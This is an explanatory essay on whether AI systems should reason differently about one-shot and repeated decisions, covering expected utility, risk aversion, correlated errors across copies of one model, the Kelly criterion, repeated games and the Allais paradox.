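# Should AI systems reason differently about one-shot decisions than about repeated ones?

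## What makes a decision one-shot

A one-shot decision is a choice the decision-maker will not face again, so its result cannot improve a later choice of the same kind. A repeated decision comes up many times in similar circumstances, so the decision-maker can add up the results and usually learn from them. AI systems now take part in both kinds of decision.

A system that ranks repair requests for a city might receive thousands every day, and within a week of crews going out, the city knows whether the request at the top of the list was a burst pipe or a dripping tap. Lepone (2026) reported in *New AI tool could help councils flag risks in social housing* that authorities in Cambridge are developing a roughly similar tool, which uses prediction to make the maintenance of social housing more efficient. New York's 311 service, through which residents report problems and ask for services or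 information, took more than eight million requests a year, or about 22,000 a day, when Kontokosta (2017) described it in *Equity in 311 Reporting*.

An AI system might advise a city on a flood barrier, a choice London now faces. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the agency and its partners have seven options for the barrier's future and must choose one by 2040 and have it working by 2070. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the whole programme of defences, including the barrier, will cost around £16.2 billion up to 2100. A system that gave its advice today would have to wait some fifty years to see whether the advice was good, and would then have no other case like London's in which to use what it learned.

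### The basic terms

A decision is a choice among acts whose outcomes depend on a state of the world that the chooser does not control and may not know. Suppose a tenant reports a damp patch on a ceiling and a repair crew has one free visit this afternoon. There are two acts (go now, or leave it for a week) and two states (a pipe has burst above the ceiling, or it has not), which makes four combinations.

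A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, rather than a single act. An example is "Go at once whenever the estimated probability of a burst pipe is 10% or more." If 1,000 requests come in and 120 reach the threshold, that one choice of policy settles all 1,000 decisions, including the 880 not to go at once.

Feedback is information about the results of earlier choices that arrives in time to change later ones. Suppose the crews make those 120 visits and find 6 burst pipes. That is 5%, but the system had given each visit at least a 10% chance of finding one, so its estimates need correcting. This result is feedback if it arrives on Friday, when the city can still correct the estimates before Monday's requests, but not if it arrives after the city has closed the scheme.

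Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If the damp patch has a 10% chance of being a burst pipe, and a burst pipe does £5,000 of damage in a week, waiting has an expected cost of £500. A £200 visit would prevent the damage, so going now saves £300 on average, even though nine in ten such visits will turn out to be unnecessary.

Expected utility is the same average, taken over how good each result is for the decision-maker rather than over money or lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it as EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of an outcome given act A, and U(o) is a number for how good that outcome is. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, a philosophy paper on repeated gambles, gives a case in which the two averages favor different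 choices. A person with $100 is offered a coin toss that pays $200 or costs $100. Accepting leaves the person with $150 on average, against $100 for declining. But suppose each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so that utility is the square root of wealth. Accepting then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √300, or about 8.66, while declining has √100, which is 10, so this person should decline. Risk aversion is the willingness to give up some expected value in return for less spread between good and bad results.

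### Four properties under one name

A well-known source of the phrase "one-shot operation" is *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which calls the ill-defined problems of public planning "wicked" problems. A chess player can lose a game, or an engineer can try out a design, with little harm to anyone else, but a planner cannot "build a freeway to see how it works" and then easily correct it. Rittel and Webber argued that every attempt counts because large public works are effectively irreversible and their consequences last a very long time.

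All of that is true of a freeway, so it is easy to miss that the argument has several parts. Another of their examples shows that the parts can occur separately. The effects of an experimental school curriculum do follow the pupils into adult life, as they wrote, but schools can teach the same curriculum to a new class every autumn, in thousands of classrooms. The decision is therefore repeated many times, but its results come too late to help. Tax rates are also on their list of wicked problems, and a government can change a tax rate one year and change it back the next.

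A decision has four properties that are better kept separate: how many times someone makes it, whether the results arrive in time to be useful, whether anyone can undo it, and how long its effects take to unfold.

All four vary even within the Thames project. The Environment Agency closes the present barrier whenever it forecasts that a tide will overtop the walls upstream. It makes this decision repeatedly, learns the result within hours, and then reopens the gates, although very frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Replacing the barrier is a decision for several generations. Securing land for the replacement falls between the two. The agency needs rights to land for every option until it picks one, and although it may secure a given site only once, it could in principle give the site up later.

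Whether results arrive "in time" depends on how often decisions are made as well as how long the results take. At 22,000 requests a day, a repair system with a one-week delay ranks about 150,000 requests before the first results come in, and any systematic error affects all of them. If a curriculum's results take thirty years, thirty year-groups will have started it before anyone knows how the first one fared. In some work, the results hardly come back at all. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, describes a contrast drawn by Robin Hogarth, who studied how people acquire intuitions. Weather forecasters get prompt, accurate feedback on each forecast, while for emergency-room physicians feedback is absent or biased, even though both may handle thousands of cases.

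Decisions made in quick succession can also be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an AI agent, such as running code or sending a message) and classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, a typical case being an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model did the classifying and all the traffic was Anthropic's, but it still amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in that sample. The stakes are higher in *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels* (2026), which replays four decades of high-water events and concerns an AI system that makes emergency decisions every hour, any one of which could lead to deaths if it is wrong.

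| Decision | How often it comes up | Do results return in time? | Can anyone undo it? | How long the effects run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking repair requests | Thousands of times a day | Yes, within a week | Mostly; a crew can go tomorrow | Days or weeks |
| Emergency orders during a coastal flood | Every hour of every flood | Yes, within hours | Not if someone drowns | Hours, or for good |
| An AI agent's email to a customer | Many times a day | Usually | No | Usually days |
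| Diagnosis in an emergency room | Many times a day | Often not | Sometimes | Hours to years |
| A new school curriculum | Every year, in many schools | No; adult outcomes take some thirty years | Not for pupils who have been through it | Decades |
| Securing a site for a future barrier | Once | Partly; the need for it is clear by 2040 | Largely | Decades |
| Replacing a flood barrier | Once in several generations | No | No, or at enormous cost | Fifty years or more |
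| Accepting a single coin-toss bet | Once | No; there is no later bet | No | Over at once |

Only the barrier is one-shot in every column, and even that depends on how one describes it. The Environment Agency expects to need a barrier with a second set of gates by 2120 whichever option it picks now. *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*, by Feng, Lin and colleagues, treats protecting Manhattan as a series of choices. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses*, the simulated planners could adjust the defences every ten years up to 2100, each time considering the observed sea level and roughly 80,000 scenarios of its future rise. Compared with earlier methods, the learned strategy for seawalls cut expected costs by 6% to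 36% under moderate carbon emissions and by 9% to 77% under high emissions.

Those savings come from a simulation, in which the program could repeat the century any number of times, while the real city goes through it only once. The information the city gets every ten years is mostly about the sea, and it would get that information whatever it had built. This is very useful for setting the height of the next stage of wall. It is weaker evidence on whether the last stage was a good choice, since a wall may stand for decades before a storm tests it.

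### Questions to ask of any decision

The columns of the table turn into four questions, and each answer bears on a different part of the reasoning.

1. How many times will this choice, or one close enough to pool with it, come up? This affects how much weight an average can carry. A city that makes thousands of £200 visits will end up near the average, and a city that builds one barrier gets one result. The circumstances must stay similar, too. By the counts in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024), New York's tree-service requests went from about 75,000 in 2019 to 139,000 in 2020, with some requests counted more than once. For AI there is the further complication that copies of one model may be making the same choice elsewhere.
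2. Will the results arrive before the next choice? If they will, the system can learn by trial and put up with a poor start. If not, it has to rely on evidence from beforehand, such as forecasts, simulations or old records, and repetition does nothing to help.
3. Can anyone undo the act, and at what price? This affects whether to experiment, and when to act at all, since keeping a choice open until more is known has a worth of its own (its option value). Repetition can make matters worse here. A 1% risk of a fatal mistake, run a hundred times, leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through without one.
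4. How long do the effects take to appear, and to end? This affects how the system estimates them. When they take decades it may have to use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome, as test scores might stand in for adult earnings.

The answers can support different ways of reasoning about the same decision. For the curriculum, it makes sense to average over many pupils, but also to be as wary of limited evidence as one would be with a barrier.

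### One rule or several

Nearly everyone would agree that these answers should affect what a system does, but they disagree about where the answers enter the calculation. The companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on rivals to expected utility, divides the standard theory into a utility function over consequences, a probability function over events, and an "aggregation norm" by which the value of an act is its expected utility. Someone who believes in one correct rule accounts for the answers in the utilities and probabilities and leaves the norm unchanged. They treat permanent damage as a very bad consequence and missing feedback as a reason for less certain probabilities.

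Changing only the inputs to the expected utility formula can reverse its recommendation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The formula also doesn't require a decision to be repeated. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* introduces expected utility theory as a family of theories about one-off decisions, although defending it for such decisions is harder than stating it.

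Rittel and Webber, by contrast, held that the optimisation methods of operations research become usable only after the most important decisions have been made, and that it is morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as if it were a tame one. They wanted planning to proceed by argument among the people involved, which is a different kind of reasoning from optimisation, but they gave no formula that a machine could follow.

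A more exact proposal leaves utilities and probabilities alone and changes the rule for combining them. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague the coin toss described above, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such tosses. Many people find both answers sensible, since the hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and a chance of loss below 0.5%. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can accommodate both answers. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* sets utility equal to money and squares the probabilities, which makes a single toss worth −100 + 0.5² × 300, or −25, and a hundred tosses worth about +4,005.

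This formula applies to both one toss and a hundred. A designer can therefore adopt a single rule under which the number of repetitions matters in its own right, so the choice between one rule and several is less stark than it sounds. The drawback is that decisions then depend heavily on the count. With these numbers, the agent refuses two tosses and accepts three.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that it should make no difference how many times a decision is faced. An avalanche has trapped ten hikers, and a rescuer can either take a 50% chance of saving all ten or save four for certain. Many people would choose to save the four. As a policy for many such rescues, though, nearly everyone would choose the gamble, which saves five on average. If the gamble could save 1,000 people and the safe option 400, the gamble would have only a 2.8% chance of failing to save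 more people in total over a hundred independent repetitions. Zhao concedes that exact repetitions are rare and that the long run may seem irrelevant to a choice nobody expects to face again, but replies that every decision still belongs to a long series of different ones, over a lifetime or across many people, and that all but the extraordinarily risk-averse would want the highest expected value chosen throughout. This reply is easier to accept for the rescuer than for the flood barrier, because it is hard to name the other decisions that would offset the loss of a city.

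## Counting how often a decision is really made

A driver may have to choose between two deadly risks once in a lifetime, if ever. A company that writes the software for 100,000 cars makes that choice for all of them in advance, and its choice applies every time one of them faces the same situation. So whether the decision is one-shot or repeated depends on who makes it.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. Self-driving cars, trading programs and nursing robots make decisions with serious consequences but, on her account, cannot bear moral responsibility, so they act as proxies for human beings. The human may be what she calls a low-level agent, such as the car's owner or the rescue coordinator whose job a machine has taken over, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can control many machines at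 once. The owner faces one decision, while the designer faces many bundled together.

Bundling these decisions is new. As Thoma points out, laws and guidelines leave drivers and medical staff a good deal of leeway, so when people made these decisions, no one could settle thousands of them at once.

### One rescue and a hundred

In Thoma's first case, a rescue centre has to send its team to one of two fatal accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody. All lives count equally, and the options are otherwise alike. Accident 2 has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives against 1, so a risk-neutral machine (one that goes by expected value alone) would always send the team there. Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1 even after reflection, and that this would be neither irrational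 nor immoral. For anyone who doubts this, she lowers the chance of saving three people at Accident 2 to 34%. The expected value there is still slightly higher, at 1.02 lives, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

Now a designer has to settle a hundred of these choices at once, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent. Always going to Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always going to Accident 2, with the original 50% chance of success, saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. (It is about 0.04%, because the gamble would have to succeed 33 times or fewer in a hundred.) Always choosing the safe option now seems unreasonably cautious to her.

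Thoma's second case is about causing deaths instead of preventing them. A self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside, and a car carrying two people is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma expects many people to stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

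Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, with about a 0.1% chance of fewer than 250 deaths. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250 deaths. Changing lanes is therefore almost certain to kill fewer people overall, even though it looks riskier to the driver.

The number of repetitions needed for this near-certainty depends on how large the advantage is. With the 34% version of the rescue, the gamble would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe option over a hundred repetitions, and getting that down to 0.5% would take more than 30,000. It is hard to imagine any rescue service facing this dilemma so often. A designer considers more cases than a user does, but not necessarily enough for the average to be reliable.

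### Whose decision it should be

Several of Thoma's arguments favour the user's perspective. If the law holds users responsible for what their machines do, it seems unfair to impose on them a choice that they did not design and that makes sense only across thousands of cases. Users are also closer to the harm, since they switch the machine on, may be in danger themselves, and may have to live with the memory. Another argument appeals to liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and powerful companies should not impose one view on matters where reasonable people disagree. Risk is one of those matters, so a car might come with a risk setting that its owner can adjust. If the designers can't find out what users want, they could adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable, because it is better to err on the side of caution with someone else's life.

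Regulators who accepted the user's perspective would have to allow more deaths. In the lane case, cars that stay in lane would kill about a hundred more people in every 100,000 such emergencies.

On the other side, designers do face the bundled choice. To build cautious machines on their users' behalf, they would have to disregard consequences that they can foresee. Thoma also draws on an argument about luck from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, two philosophers who have written on autonomous vehicle crashes. Whether a particular car gets into such an emergency is largely a matter of chance, so it seems unfair to blame its owner and not the thousands of others who bought the same car and used it in the same way. Standard practice in AI already fits the designers' perspective, since engineers build or train a machine to maximise the expected value of an objective function, a score for how well it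 meets its goals. Thoma calls this a tacit endorsement of the high-level view.

That view also has drawbacks. Some machines would save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, and their users would have to live with a decision they would never have made. Companies and governments would also gain control over choices that individuals used to make.

Users can't agree to the designer's policy on the grounds that it benefits everyone, as they might agree to a shared driving style that prevents traffic jams. The emergencies in Thoma's cases are independent, so what other people's cars do has no effect on the odds in mine. A risk-averse owner therefore gains nothing in his own emergency from having the risk-neutral rule imposed on everyone. Saying that designers and users share responsibility doesn't help either, because someone still has to decide which version of the problem the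 machine is solving. Thoma does not think the right answer is obvious and allows that it may vary by context.

Most of these arguments concern the people who control the machines, but the interests of the people in danger matter too. Suppose that one person is trapped at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2, and that none of the four knew beforehand which accident they would be in. Each had a one-in-four chance of rescue under the safe policy and a three-in-eight chance under the gamble, so all four would have had reason to prefer the gamble. This seems to me the better argument for risk neutrality in the rescue case, because it holds even if the choice comes up only once. It is weaker once people know which accident they are in, because the person at Accident 1 would then be giving up a certain rescue.

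### One patient or many

Thoma's argument relies on people judging a hundred cases differently from one. People often do this with money, as Samuelson's colleague did with his coin tosses. Medicine is a harder test, because the gains and losses fall on different people.

In *Discrepancy between Medical Decisions for Individual Patients and for Groups*, Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) gave physicians and students written cases and asked some about one patient and others about a group of comparable patients. Physicians considering one patient were more likely to order a cheap extra test that might help. In another case, students considered a treatment for a woman with a blood condition. The treatment was beneficial on average but could do harm, and students recommended it more often for one woman than for many women like her. With money, people usually show the opposite pattern and accept a favorable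 gamble more readily when it is repeated.

The effect in the students' case was small. The number of patients accounted for about 4% of the variation in their answers, and for well under 1% when other researchers repeated the case exactly. Wording may have contributed, since people naturally state a risk to one patient as a probability and a risk to a group as a frequency, and they sometimes reason differently about the two. In a test that separated wording from the number of patients, 168 resident physicians, medical students and undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, either for one patient or for 1,000. The number of patients made no significant difference to where they ranked "no vaccine". Yet 73% of the undergraduates who answered a follow-up question thought "no vaccine" would look better or worse from the other perspective.

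A plausible explanation is that people will offset gains against losses when both fall on the same person but not when they fall on different people. Five wins of $200 and five losses of $100 leave a gambler $500 better off. If five patients each gain ten years of life and five others each lose two, the net gain is 40 years, but it does not compensate the five who lost. When Redelmeier and Tversky later asked about giving a risky treatment for knee pain repeatedly to the same patient, physicians and students did become more willing to recommend it, as they would with repeated bets.

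So a designer who surveys the public about the bundled version of a choice may not get the risk-neutral answer Thoma expects. The arithmetic of the hundred rescues is right whatever people say, but it is persuasive only to someone who thinks one person's rescue can make up for another's death.

### Copies that fail together

The arithmetic also depends on the hundred rescues being independent, as Thoma acknowledges. In practice, the same storm or faulty batch of equipment may affect several rescues. If copies of one AI model direct the rescues, they also have the model's mistakes in common.

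A little correlation does a great deal of damage to an average. Let σ² be the variance of the number of people saved in one rescue, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, and let ρ be the correlation between any two rescues, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out alike. For n rescues,

Var(total) = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

Each gamble at Accident 2 saves either nobody or three people, and both results are 1.5 away from the mean, so σ² is 2.25. If the rescues are independent, the variance of the total over a hundred is 225, and the standard deviation is 15 lives. Saving fewer than 100 people would mean falling more than 50 short of the average, which is over three standard deviations and almost never happens. With a correlation of 0.1, the bracket becomes 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which raises the variance to about 2,450 and the standard deviation to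 49.5 lives. A shortfall of more than 50 is then about one standard deviation or more, and has a probability of about 16% under the normal curve.

| Number of rescues | Chance the gamble saves fewer than the safe option, if independent | The same chance, with a correlation of 0.1 | Number of independent rescues that would average out as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 22% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.04% | 16% | 9.2 |
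| 1,000 | Practically zero | 15% | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 15% | 10.0 |

The percentages in the table use the normal approximation. Beyond the first hundred or so rescues, more repetition hardly helps, because a million rescues with this correlation average out no better than ten independent ones. A developer with a million users might therefore have far fewer effective repetitions than users.

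The approximation can also hide how severe the bad outcomes are. Suppose a common factor has a one-in-ten chance of making all hundred rescues succeed or fail together, and the rescues are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two rescues is again 0.1. The chance of saving fewer than 100 people is only about 5%, but in nearly all of those cases the service saves nobody.

If the rescues are correlated, the gamble still saves 150 lives on average, so a designer who cares only about expected value would still choose it. But Thoma called caution unreasonable because the gamble was almost certain to do better, which is no longer true when the rescues are correlated.

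Things are worse if the copies share a wrong estimate. Suppose the model puts the chance of success at Accident 2 at 50% when it is really 30%. Every copy then chooses the gamble, even though it saves 0.9 lives on average, fewer than the safe option. Over a hundred otherwise independent rescues, the chance of saving fewer people than the safe option would have is about 78%, and over a thousand it is about 99%. A hundred human coordinators would make mistakes too, but some would guess too high and others too low, and at least a few would send the team to Accident 1. A single model repeats the same error, which makes an overall loss almost certain over enough rescues unless results come back soon enough for someone to correct it.

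Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how the company wants them to think and behave, says that Claude differs from a human professional partly because all copies of a model generation have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Their choices are therefore highly correlated, and a consistent mistake adds up. Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

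This amounts to taking Thoma's high-level perspective inside a single conversation. Suppose a million people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a clear answer is worth £2 to each of them in avoided accidents. Answering them all is then worth about £2 million. If one of them wants to hurt someone, refusing is better only if the answer would enable that person to do more than £2 million worth of additional harm. A copy that considers only one message sees a questioner who is almost certainly harmless. It has to consider all million to compare the benefits with the harm, and either could be larger.

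### When repetition calls for more caution

Repetition makes the gamble more attractive in both of Thoma's cases, but less attractive when one bad result is enough to ruin everything, as with the 1% risk of a fatal mistake taken a hundred times. Even at 0.1% each time, taking the risk 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of disaster if the risks are independent. To keep the total risk to 1%, the risk of each act would have to be no more than about one in 100,000. A user who sees a single run of an AI agent could therefore reasonably accept a risk that its developer, who has to account for many runs, should not.

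Correlation has a more complicated effect here. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 runs share a hidden flaw, and no risk otherwise. The chance of any disaster is then 0.1%, but if one happens, a thousand happen together. The expected number of disasters is one, the same as if each run had an independent 0.1% risk. If one disaster is as bad as a thousand, the shared flaw is much better than independent risks. If the damage grows with each failure, and especially if a thousand simultaneous failures would overwhelm whoever has to respond, independent risks may be better.

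Repeated bets can also ruin a player without any single catastrophic loss, if each result multiplies what is left. For example, a fair coin toss might add 50% to a player's wealth on heads and remove 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% a round, so players who start with $100 and stake everything each time have an average of about $13,150 after 100 rounds. But each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. The median player gets 50 of each and ends up with $100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish ahead, and a few enormous winnings account for the high average.

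The player does better by staking only part of the money. If the stake is a fraction f of current wealth, heads multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. Over a long run the two come up about equally often, so the typical growth rate per round is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

This is greatest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f). Multiplying out gives 0.5 − 0.2f = 0.4 + 0.2f, so f is 0.25 and the player should stake a quarter of current wealth each round. A head and a tail then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9, or 1.0125, and the median player turns $100 into about $186 after 100 rounds. This is the Kelly criterion, named after John Kelly, the Bell Labs researcher who published it in 1956.

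With enough rounds, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction. Samuelson argued in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big Though Years to Act Are Long* (1979) that this doesn't mean everyone should bet this way. Maximising the growth rate is the same as maximising expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, but not everyone has that utility function. A person who values every dollar equally should stake everything each round, because the average result is $13,150, compared with about $346 for the Kelly bettor, however likely they are to end up with 52 cents. A more cautious person, whose utility is minus one divided by wealth, should stake only about an eighth. For both people, the best fraction is the same whether they play ten rounds or ten thousand.

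I think Samuelson is right, and his objection applies to Thoma's argument too. An option that is almost certain to do better can still be the worse prospect if its unlikely outcomes are bad enough. Those outcomes are only moderately bad in the hundred independent rescues and in the lane case, but they can be much worse when each loss shrinks the stake for the next round. So before relying on a large number of repetitions, the designer needs to know whether the results add or multiply. A failed rescue in Leeds doesn't change a rescue centre's chances in Bristol, but an AI agent that loses 40% of a company's trading account has less to trade with the next day.

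### Repeated dealings with other players

The repeated choices so far have been against chance. Repetition matters for a different reason when the choice is against another player, who can remember what happened last time and respond to it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

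Now suppose the game continues, with each round counting for a fraction δ of the one before, either because the players are impatient or because there may not be a next round. Suppose also that both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. So cooperation can last if the next round matters at least half as much as this one, but it isn't guaranteed, since two players who both expect defection will go on defecting. And if both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to in the one before, and so on back to the start.

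For an AI model, it is unclear who plays the next round. One copy may negotiate with a supplier on Monday and keep no memory of it, and a different copy may handle the supplier's call on Tuesday. If the Monday copy cares only about its own conversation, it is playing a one-shot game and should defect. But the supplier remembers Monday's negotiation. If the supplier knows that both copies are the same model working for the same company, defecting on Monday will hurt the company on Tuesday, so a copy that acts for the company should put a high value on the next round.

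The reputation therefore attaches to whatever the other side can recognise, which might be the model, the company using it or a single account. It will be weak if suppliers can't tell which model they are dealing with, or if an update changes the model's behaviour from one week to the next. A developer that wants cooperation to last has a reason to make its models identifiable and their behaviour consistent.

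In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) studied how models behave when they have a history to go on. GPT-4 and several other models played short repeated games against one another, simple fixed strategies and people. The models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type, where looking after one's own interests pays. But after the other player defected once, GPT-4 kept defecting, even when that player returned to cooperating. The models did worse at the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to do the same thing but each prefers a different option. People often take turns in this game, but GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred option. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

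GPT-4 came out in 2023 and much stronger models have replaced it, so these habits may be gone. The set-up matters more here, because the researchers included the results of earlier rounds in each prompt to show the model how its partner had behaved. A copy that starts a new conversation without such a record can't punish a supplier who cheated another copy an hour earlier, or repay one who dealt fairly. Whether a model's encounters form a repeated game depends partly on what its developer lets the copies remember.

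## Choosing a decision rule for a single choice

The usual reason for maximising expected value is that it works well in the long run. By the law of large numbers, the average result of enough independent gambles almost certainly comes close to their expected value. In the earlier repair example, a £200 visit to a damp patch saves £300 on average, but no single visit saves that amount. One in ten saves £4,800 and the rest waste £200. Over 1,000 independent visits, the average saving has about a 95% chance of being within £93 of £300. Over 100,000, it will probably be within about £9.

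Reasoning from long-run averages doesn't help someone who will choose only once. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an example in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878). A person must draw one card from one of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings eternal bliss and a black one everlasting woe. The person should clearly draw from the first pack, which gives a 96% chance of bliss. But there will be no second draw, so there is no average for the results to approach.

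Peirce's answer was that people can reason logically about chance only if they care about an unlimited community, whose many choices together make up a long run. Zhao gives a similar reply about the rescuer, that every decision belongs to a long series of different decisions. Peirce's answer is an odd explanation of the card case, because the last person alive would have just as much reason to choose the mostly red pack.

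The long-run argument also relies on the assumption that someone making a single choice has reason to favour the option that will probably turn out better, which is what Peirce was asking about. Adopting a policy for 1,000 repair visits is itself a single choice, and the reason to adopt it is that it will very probably turn out better.

Peirce's puzzle shows that probabilities matter to a single choice, but not that expected value is the right way to use them. Both packs offer the same two results, so anyone who wants a higher chance of the better result will choose the first pack. The choice is harder when one option offers a smaller chance of a larger gain.

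### What the axioms require

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern offered a justification that doesn't refer to repetition. It starts from axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. Andreoni and Sprenger name four: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble that yields either A or C is as good as B, so no result is infinitely better or worse than the others. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases.

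Suppose a flood scheme can end in full protection, partial protection or a flooded town, and we assign full protection a utility of 1 and a flooded town a utility of 0. By continuity, an official would consider some gamble between full protection and a flooded town exactly as good as guaranteed partial protection. If that gamble has an 80% chance of full protection, partial protection has a utility of 0.8.

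Suppose a scheme has a 50% chance of full protection, a 40% chance of partial protection and a 10% chance of a flood. Independence means the official can replace "partial protection" with the equivalent 80% gamble without making the scheme better or worse. The scheme is then as good as a 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82 chance of full protection, with a flood otherwise. Its expected utility is therefore 0.82, which is higher than the 0.8 for certain partial protection.

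In effect, the axioms of utility theory reduce every choice to Peirce's choice between two packs of cards, where both packs offer the same two results but differ in the chance of the better one. The derivation does not depend on a second draw. *Additional tests of utility theory under unique and repeated conditions* (Keren, 1991) accordingly calls independence of long-run considerations a fundamental postulate of utility theory.

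The axioms don't determine how much risk the official should accept, though. A more cautious colleague might consider partial protection as good as a 95% chance of full protection. The scheme would then have a utility of 0.88, and this colleague would choose partial protection. The official and the colleague both satisfy every axiom. So the argument supports maximising expected utility, with utilities that reflect a person's own attitude to risk. A designer who wants a machine to maximise the expected number of lives saved needs a further argument for treating every additional life as equally valuable.

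### The axiom that critics reject

Critics usually reject independence. The French economist Maurice Allais challenged it in 1953 with two pairs of gambles. In a common version with dollar prizes, a person draws one of 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
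| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because it makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is much bigger. But A and C are identical on the first eleven tickets, and so are B and D. On the other 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

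Defenders of the axiom say that a person who draws ticket 40 gets the same prize whichever gamble in the pair they chose, so ticket 40 can't be a reason to choose one over the other. Critics reply that some features of a gamble, such as whether it guarantees a good result, depend on all the tickets together. A defender can also say that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than getting nothing when no certain million was on offer. That makes the usual answers consistent with the axiom, but if every such difference counts as a different outcome, the axiom rules out very little.

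### A hundred bets but not one

Samuelson's colleague refused a single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, but offered to take a hundred such tosses. He explained that he would feel the loss more than the gain. *Ambiguity aversion in the long run* (Liu and Colman, 2009) quotes his answer and Samuelson's verdict that it was a fallacy.

In his proof, Samuelson assumes that the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 tosses, he would therefore rather stop than take another, however they turned out, so a hundred tosses must be worse for him than 99. For the same reason, 99 must be worse than 98, and so on down to none. He must therefore refuse the hundred tosses, even though they would almost certainly make him money.

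The assumption is strong. As Johanna Thoma points out in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, it covers every level from $9,900 below the colleague's present wealth to $19,800 above it. If each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before, refusing at all these levels means the value of an extra dollar at least halves with every $300 he gains. After he gains $3,000, it would be less than a thousandth of what it was. Thoma cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin that a person like this should also refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000, though hardly anyone would refuse that bet.

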